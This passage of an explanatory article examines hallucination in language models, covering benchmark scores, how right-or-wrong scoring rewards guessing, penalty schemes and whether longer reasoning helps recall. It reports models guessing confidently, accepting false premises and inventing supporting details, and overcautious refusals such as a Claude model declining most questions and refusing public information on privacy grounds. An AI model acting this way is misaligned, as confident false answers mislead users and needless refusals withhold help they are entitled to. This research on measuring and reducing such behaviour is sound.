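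The results were different for questions about people. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran their internal safety tests on each other's systems. OpenAI (2025) used a test that takes names from Wikidata, a public database, and asks the model to write a person's bio or give a date for their infobox. A reply counts as a hallucination if any detail is wrong. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both did better on this test than o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o did best of all.

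On PersonQA, GPT-4o had a higher hallucination rate than o3, at 52% against 33%. The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite orders, though both come from one company and are about people. The rule about single errors may be responsible, because it penalises long, detailed biographies. The wording of the prompts may also be responsible. One prompt was about how "the allegations" had affected the career of Asa Benveniste, a poet and printer who died in 1990. o3 accepted that there were allegations, replying that recent ones had come too late to matter, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise.

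The Claude models in the exercise, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, had extremely low hallucination rates with reasoning switched on because they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. On the test about people, they declined almost ten times as often as o3, which gave more than twice as many fully correct replies. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for all three models. Suppose that ratio is one to one. A model that answers every question then gets 50% wrong, and one that declines 70% of them gets 15% wrong. The second model's hallucination rate over all questions is less than a third of the first's, though both are right half the time when they answer.

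Some of the refusals were well placed. Both Claude models declined only a third of the history questions, which nearly all the models answered relatively well, and far more of the music questions, which they answered badly. But Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the music questions and still got only a quarter of the rest right. It also refused, on privacy grounds, to say where an Indian YouTuber had married, although the venue was public knowledge and Opus 4 named it. Refusals of that kind don't show whether the model knows the answer.

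OpenAI objects to these tests, including its own, because they switch off search. It says its models score extremely well on the same questions when they can browse, which makes SimpleQA "almost trivial". It suggests that developers optimise models assuming they will have a browser, and that the models struggle without one. This is a fair point about how people use ChatGPT, which browses by default. It applies less to software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, since OpenAI notes that many of those queries use no browsing tools. A closed-book test also shows what a model does when it lacks a fact, which still matters if a search finds nothing.

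### AA-Omniscience

SimpleQA dates from 2024. For more recent models, the fullest closed-book record is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and a filtering step removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models get no tools and are told to admit when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

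A grading model sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted. It can be strict. The answer "1.5" is wrong if the key gives the software version as "1.5.0". On the other hand, a reply that disclaims any knowledge and then floats two names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. Jackson and colleagues calculate two measures from these grades:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

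net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score zero. Only three of the 36 models tested in November 2025 scored above zero, so such a model would have ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

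Fable 5.1's net score is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrongly. The hallucination rate divides that 22% by the 32% of questions it got less than fully right, which gives about 69%. This means that when Fable 5.1 doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times out of three, but it does have the right answer to most of these questions.

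For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the percentage of right answers, then

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

which makes c about 59 and the share of wrong answers about 5%. The same arithmetic works for the models of 2025, though they answered the original question set.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
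|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable's is 69%. Haiku's rate is lower because it had about 2.6 times as many questions that it didn't answer correctly, and it abstained on most of them.

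Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 per hundred questions, and 17 fewer wrong ones. Which model ranks higher depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, which puts Carbon 8 points ahead. Jackson and colleagues mention halving the penalty as an option for a later version, which would give Fable 5.1 about 57 and Carbon about 56.

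A model that knows almost nothing can also have a very low hallucination rate. An earlier copy of the Artificial Analysis rankings listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, which presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

Hallucination rates can rise or fall between successive models from one company. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. As a share of all questions, however, wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24%, right answers rose by nearly as much, and the net score stayed level. Some of the answers also came from an older Claude model, to which Anthropic routes requests that its safety filters flag. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions it put to Fable 5.

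In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI reported a lower hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (4.2% against 12.2% on an internal test). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI changed the rates to 2% and 9.4% within hours and restored the original figures by the next day. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the original figures and nearly five times in the revised ones. OpenAI said that the changes were corrections and that most such tests vary by a few points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that Astra's system card gives "barely any details" of the hallucination test and omits even the number of questions.

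An outside measurement also shows a decline. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The announcement doesn't give the accuracy itself, but if it was a little over 60% for Astra, as its net score of 44 at a lower effort setting suggests, then wrong answers fell from nearly 40% of all questions to about 20%. Both are reasoning models, so by this estimate OpenAI roughly halved the errors without giving up reasoning.

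## Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Models with similar knowledge can abstain at very different rates, so how often a model gives a false answer doesn't depend on knowledge alone. The most widely discussed explanation for guessing is how developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for any other reply, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer.

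Let p be the probability that a model's best answer is right. Its expected score is then

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Answering never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right. For example, a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of matching someone's birthday. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. An accuracy ranking would still place it above a model that always abstains, which would score zero but give no false answers.

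The same holds when the score is a reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model answers a question in a share a of its attempts and abstains in the rest. Its average reward is

R = a × p

which rises with a for any p above zero. Training adjusts the weights to raise R, and so pushes a towards 1.

DeepSeek's procedure compares sixteen attempts at the same question, which makes the incentive to guess easy to calculate. Suppose eight attempts are abstentions and eight are guesses, one of them right. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The correct guess scores about +3.9, and each wrong guess or abstention scores −0.26. Together the guesses score +2.1 and the abstentions −2.1, so guessing becomes more likely. If all eight guesses had been wrong, all sixteen rewards would have been equal and the question would not have changed the weights.

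### Where the errors start and why they stay

Kalai and colleagues, who made this argument well known in 2025, start with pretraining. They compare writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them drawn from error-free training text and half of them random plausible errors. A language model can sort the pile if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They prove that

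error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: it is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text.

The factor of two arises because each error has a weight of only 1/(2E) in the pile, but the model writes any error that passes the threshold with a probability of at least 1/E. Valid statements that fall below the threshold cause errors less directly. A calibrated model must give the statements below the threshold as much total probability as they have in the training text. The few valid ones among them can't account for all of it, so the rest goes to errors.

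For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones any better than chance, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

The share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text serves as an estimate of how much that text missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday sentences in a large sample are about people mentioned in no other sentence, roughly a fifth of any further birthday sentences will be about people missing from the sample. Kalai and Vempala (2023) derived a bound of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for text without questions or abstentions, and the 2025 paper extends it to both.

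None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining would never produce such a program, because it would predict ordinary text very badly, but post-training could move a model some way toward this behavior.

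Kalai and colleagues blame leaderboards for the fact that post-training hasn't reduced hallucinations further. Developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their effect on benchmark scores, and nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" can still score below a hallucination.

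The claim that leaderboards shape models this way is plausible, but nobody has compared developers who select by accuracy with developers who don't. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, tested the narrower claim that accuracy would count against a method that reduces hallucination. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its own two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

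| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered accuracy in all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

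### A stated confidence target

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model so in the question. If a wrong answer costs L points, a correct one earns 1 and an abstention 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

They set L through a confidence target t, with L = t/(1 − t). Answering then beats abstaining when

p > (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

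Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, or p > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the target. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% target.) A target of zero has no penalty, which makes it the same as ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

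Graders can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only above 75% confidence.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams use or have used them, as did the American SAT in earlier years. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, and that the main benchmarks should adopt it instead of leaving it to separate hallucination tests. If the penalty is unstated, the model has to infer how cautious to be, and a bold model will score best under one penalty and a cautious one under another. With a stated penalty, a single model can in principle score best at every level, by guessing only when the penalty makes it worthwhile and abstaining otherwise.

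Current models adjust to a stated penalty, but not enough. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models that the scoring favoured answering only above 50% confidence, Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at confidence targets of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero. They still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was well below the target.

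Adding the two-answer check raised every model's score once the rules were in the prompt, even with no penalty for errors. With no penalty, however, the check never abstained and instead picked the better of two answers, so that gain is less impressive than it sounds.

### Break-even penalties

The penalty at which two models change places shows how much a ranking owes to guessing. If OpenAI's PersonQA rates are shares of all questions, subtracting L points for each wrong answer leaves o3 ahead of o1 as long as

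59 − 33L > 47 − 16L

which means 12 > 17L, or L below about 0.71. The corresponding confidence target is 0.71/1.71, or about 0.41.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence target | o3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 47 |
| 0.71 | 41% | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 50% | 26 | 31 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | −1 |

The 41% is also o3's net gain in correct answers divided by its additional attempts. In every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and got 12 more right. Someone who would accept an answer with a 41% chance of being right should prefer o3, and anyone who requires a higher chance should prefer o1. The result depends on which o1 figures are used. With those from OpenAI's February card, the break-even penalty is only 0.31. Neither model was told of any penalty, and each might have answered differently if it had been.

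OpenAI's own example, which compares o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, is far more lopsided. Kalai and colleagues use it to show that o4-mini is slightly more accurate, at 24% to 22%, although it made almost three times as many errors. In every hundred questions, o4-mini answered 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting more than 2/49 of a point, or about 0.04, for each wrong answer would therefore reverse the ranking.

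A model that abstains might be withholding answers it could have given correctly. We can check this with figures from Kalai and colleagues, who reran the comparison in 2026. The newer model, which they call GPT-5-mini, attempted 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When they told it that only correct answers counted and that it should make its best guess, it attempted nearly every question. Its accuracy across all questions rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so most of the abstentions had been justified.

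### Training experiments with unanswerable questions

These calculations show what a scoring rule favours, but not whether training under such a rule makes models abstain less. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using four small open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one of Meta's Llama models. They trained each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so models could always abstain, but they received no reward for it.

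They then gave the models questions with no answer: 600 word problems with defects such as missing information, 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens live, and 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered. In one altered problem, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive positive integers, and the task is to find that number from the average of the rest. In the original, the run starts at 1. Without that condition, a model trained in the standard way assumed there were eighteen numbers and answered 37.

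Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the defective word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusal rates fell for all the models and ended below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test. But the rates were not high before training. A model that declines 30% of unanswerable problems already invents answers to most of the rest, so this training made an existing fault worse.

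Shi and colleagues got a more telling result when they changed the reward by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the defective word problems and 90% of the altered competition problems. The learning algorithm and the other 90% of the training problems were unchanged, so reinforcement learning itself can't be what suppresses abstention.

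This also indicates that the reward determines which replies remain after reinforcement learning, although a general narrowing of the model's outputs may well contribute. Studies in the survey by Hu and colleagues find that reinforcement learning causes such narrowing, which could by itself eliminate a reply that the model gave only three times in ten.

But accuracy fell, from 90% to 85% on grade-school problems for the same model and by up to ten points elsewhere. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, still declined only 4% of the defective word problems, and its behaviour didn't change much until 30% of the problems in the mix were unanswerable.

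The altered reward still gave nothing for "I don't know" on a problem that had an answer, however hard the problem was. The models were therefore learning to spot defective questions more than to admit ignorance, a limit that matters for questions about people. Shi and colleagues see evidence of a broader effect in the factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% after the mixed training. But the answerable tests were all in mathematics, and the factual questions were all unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

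*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was much broader, testing 20 models on over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets that call for abstention. Some questions lack a necessary detail, such as when a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or ask about events after the model's training. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

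Abstention dropped by an average of 24% in two reasoning models compared with the ordinary assistants they were built from. It dropped even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were otherwise more accurate. This is weaker evidence about rewards than it looks, because both models, a distilled Llama model and s1.1, learned from worked examples of reasoning, and no right-or-wrong reward acted on either directly.

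Tülu 3 provides a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. In most categories, abstention improved as the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between replies. Abstention fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and instruction-following, as expected if right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. On questions with missing context, however, it had already dropped sharply during the training on example replies, before the model received any such rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included too few questions of this kind.

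Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the reasoning models often expressed doubt in the chain of thought but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that models have a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty. Their results seem to fit the incentive account better, at least in part, because the models have some doubt but training has made them less likely to express it in their answers.

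### Objections

When wrong answers are penalized, a model that never answers can outscore one that does. It scores zero, which would have beaten all four frontier models at the 75% and 90% confidence targets, and would beat o3 on PersonQA if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 1.8 points. A model that judges its confidence well and answers only when it exceeds the target will score above zero. Kalai and colleagues also want results at several penalties, including none, where a model that never answers comes last. If a capable model scores below zero at a 90% target, nobody should rely on its unprompted answers when they need to be 90% sure.

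Users may also dislike a model that declines half their questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. The right amount of caution depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. A test can cover both cases by stating a confidence target, but they concede that people rarely state one when they ask real questions, so the model still has to estimate how much an error would matter. If customers prefer a confident answer to none, developers will still have a commercial reason to build models that guess, even if the benchmarks change.

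The scoring argument is weakest at explaining the PersonQA result that made hallucination in reasoning models famous. OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning, and both were to be judged on the same leaderboards, yet o3 apparently abstained far less often. Pressure to guess that applied to both models can't explain the difference unless it was stronger or lasted longer for o3. That is possible, but OpenAI has published too little about o3's training to check. The pressure also isn't unique to reasoning models, since GPT-4o rarely abstained on SimpleQA.

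Developers can also resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini and the main leaderboards still did not account for abstention. Scoring is therefore a good explanation for why models guess by default, but not for why two particular models differ in how often they guess.

Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing conclusive, a right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing. Search also can't answer some questions, such as those about an unlisted birthday.

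### Whether test makers have adopted penalties

By April 2026, some tests of factual knowledge penalized wrong answers, but the main leaderboards did not. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite a score that works the same way in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Under both, a model does best by answering only when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for medical advice and probably too high for uses where a wrong answer does little harm.

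The ten benchmarks in their survey, most of which they checked in mid-2025, still gave little or no credit for abstaining. SimpleQA counts abstentions separately, but developers often report only a single accuracy figure from it in their announcements. Humanity's Last Exam asks models how confident they are and publishes a calibration error beside their accuracy. But a model that got every question wrong and gave its confidence as 0% each time would have a perfect calibration score.

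## What longer reasoning does to factual recall

Right-or-wrong scoring helps explain why models guess, but not how the reasoning before an answer affects factual recall. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which can help it recall a fact stored in its weights that it can't produce immediately. It can also invent a detail while reasoning and then base a confident answer on it.

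### Facts a model holds but can't produce

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, separates the two cases using only the models' replies. One of its example facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

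To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers show it the opening of a Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue. Assistants don't always continue a text in the expected way, so the researchers also give the model the same passage followed by a direct question. The model gets eight tries at each task, without a chain of thought. The researchers count the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable replies to either task are correct.

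The recall test is stricter and leaves out the passage. It asks where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk, each in two different wordings. To pass, the model must get most of its replies right on each of the four questions. Calderon and colleagues applied both tests to 13 models and 2,150 facts, with reasoning switched off and on.

| Model | Not stored | Stored, recalled at once | Stored, recalled only with reasoning | Stored, never recalled |
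|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0% | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

(The rows omit the few facts that a model answered with reasoning although it had failed the storage test.)

GPT-5 had stored 33.7% of the facts but could not recall them immediately. Reasoning recovered 21.5 of those points, or 64%. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of such facts, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that failed the storage test. If reasoning worked mainly by deducing answers from other facts, this difference would probably be smaller, since none of the questions needs more than one step.

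Reasoning made the models trained for it more consistently right. More varied answers can't explain this, because variety would only make it more likely that one of the eight answers is right by luck. Google's Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step, became less consistent. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit may depend on training, though the model families differ in other ways too.

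Reasoning helped most where immediate recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised recall by 11 percentage points for the popular facts and 20 for the rare ones. GPT-5 had more trouble with reversed questions, such as which band played at the Boardwalk, than with direct ones, and reasoning nearly closed that gap. Given four options, models could usually identify the answer to a reversed question as easily as the answer to a direct one, so they had stored the connection in both directions.

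The storage rate of 95% or more can't be applied to SimpleQA or PersonQA. It was measured on facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in their training text. That may explain why the rate is so high despite evidence that models learn rare facts poorly. The birthday of someone without an article is a much rarer kind of fact. The 100 words of context may also make some answers easier to guess, although the researchers tried to screen those out.

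The Gemma results suggest that size helps recall. Without reasoning, the smallest Gemma model recalled about 6% of the facts it held, and the largest about 47%. The largest model had more unrecalled facts only because it held five times as many facts. By contrast, Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly*, quotes Calderon as saying that larger models and more data don't help if the facts are already encoded.

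### Why writing helps

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain of thought gives it more computation before it answers. The reasoning may also help recall by mentioning related facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations separately on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

To separate the effect of extra computation from the content of the reasoning, the researchers replaced the model's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. In one case, the model without reasoning gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. It gave the correct year, 2018, with either its own reasoning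 or enough filler, but not with a single "Let me think."

More filler helped only up to a point. On SimpleQA Verified the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

To isolate the effect of a chain of thought's content, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts it mentioned, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with reasoning switched off. The model had first named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length. Lists of facts helped more than filler across both question sets.

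This fits the account of memory as linked features. Each king's name in the text activates associations that the question alone didn't, and some of them help the model recall the next king's name.

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to related facts, but that depends on the measure. They mainly count a question as answered if any of up to 100 attempts is right, and by that measure filler did much worse than ordinary reasoning. They report single-attempt accuracy with ordinary reasoning of 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly higher than with filler. Users normally see one answer, so the extra computation may matter more in practice than the related facts.

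Developers have mostly trained models to reason on mathematics and code, which may leave room to improve their recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that prompting models to think step by step improved their recall but not their mathematics, which suggests that they weren't already reasoning about facts as well as they could. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions then raised performance on TriviaQA by 9.9%, perhaps by teaching the models to search their memory better. It raised performance on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen for their difficulty, by only 0.6%.

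### When a step is invented

The related facts a model recalls while reasoning come from the same weights as its answer and can be just as wrong. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 chains of thought for each question and had a search-enabled model check every fact in them. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of the chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

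Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false steps and more false answers. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought for the same question, plotting each question's success rate with false steps against its rate without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 would roughly mean that false steps made no difference. If the line passes close to the origin, a question that the model answered correctly half the time with clean steps would be answered correctly about 42% of the time with a false one. False steps still make a difference, but a much smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

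Even this comparison doesn't prove that the false step caused the false answer, because nobody inserted the errors deliberately. An unlucky start could have led to both. Still, selecting only chains of thought whose stated facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, though a system would need some way to check those facts.

### More reasoning, more answers

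*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tests whether thinking longer reduces errors by varying the amount of reasoning in 14 models, including GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. None of the models could search. They answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from the memory test in the FACTS benchmark, and all 824 from FRAMES, whose questions often combine several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died).

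Some of the models have a setting for reasoning effort or a token budget. To lengthen the reasoning of the Qwen3 models and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the researchers instead added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning. They told most models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer over 80% of the questions when given that instruction, so the researchers left it out of the prompts for those two. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly.

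Longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy in most models. o4-mini's chains of thought grew more than eightfold while its accuracy barely changed. On SimpleQA, wrong answers rose by about 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. They fell by more than 12 points for a distilled Qwen model and by 4.4 for Grok-3 mini.

Most of these changes came from the models answering more or less often. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained in 93.1% of cases and gave the right answer in the rest. The 95.0% figure is a little less striking than it looks, because a new wrong answer must replace either an abstention or a right answer, and a small model has few right answers to lose on SimpleQA.

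These results don't necessarily contradict Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers a large share of the facts a model holds but can't recall immediately. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues mostly compared longer reasoning with shorter. When Zhao and colleagues also switched reasoning off, or set it to its minimum in the GPT-5 models, the results were different. The table gives the SimpleQA results, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

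| Model | Right, without → with reasoning | Wrong, without → with reasoning | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |

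GPT-5 got twice as many questions right and fewer wrong after an average of only 477 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got more right, but it attempted far more questions, so the share of its answers that were correct barely changed. Qwen3-8B recalled nothing extra and abstained more often. A few hundred tokens of reasoning may be enough for a model to recall most of what it can, and reasoning beyond that mainly changes how often it answers.

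Sampling several separate answers and taking the most common one reduced errors more than longer reasoning did. With 15 samples instead of one, wrong answers fell in all five models tested, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, again mostly through abstention. If a fact isn't stored in the model, separate attempts tend to produce different answers, whereas a single long chain of thought can keep adding support for its first guess.

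Zhao and colleagues describe such a case in gpt-oss-20b. At low effort, the model considered a few possible years for an award and abstained. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a website that it couldn't open, and ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Research surveyed by Hu and colleagues similarly found that models reviewing their own reasoning mostly confirm it and rarely change the answer.

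As further evidence, Zhao and colleagues report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens. The model did spend more of its text returning to that answer at high effort, but no experiment has shown that the repetition caused the confidence.

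### What reasoning can't add

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the limit. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, like the 365 possible birthdays of someone about whom the model knows nothing else. However the model reasons, its answer depends only on the question and on its weights. It therefore can't contain more information about the truth than the weights do. If I is that information, then

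chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, I is zero and the bound is about 88%. A random guess misses 99.7% of the time. Because abstentions count as failures, the formula bounds accuracy but doesn't predict the hallucination rate, which also depends on how often the model answers.

The limit doesn't stop a model from recovering facts it holds, because I is large for those facts and the difficulty is in using it. Search also gets around the limit by bringing in new information. On 200 hard research questions, more reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its rate of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

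### Actions o3 never took

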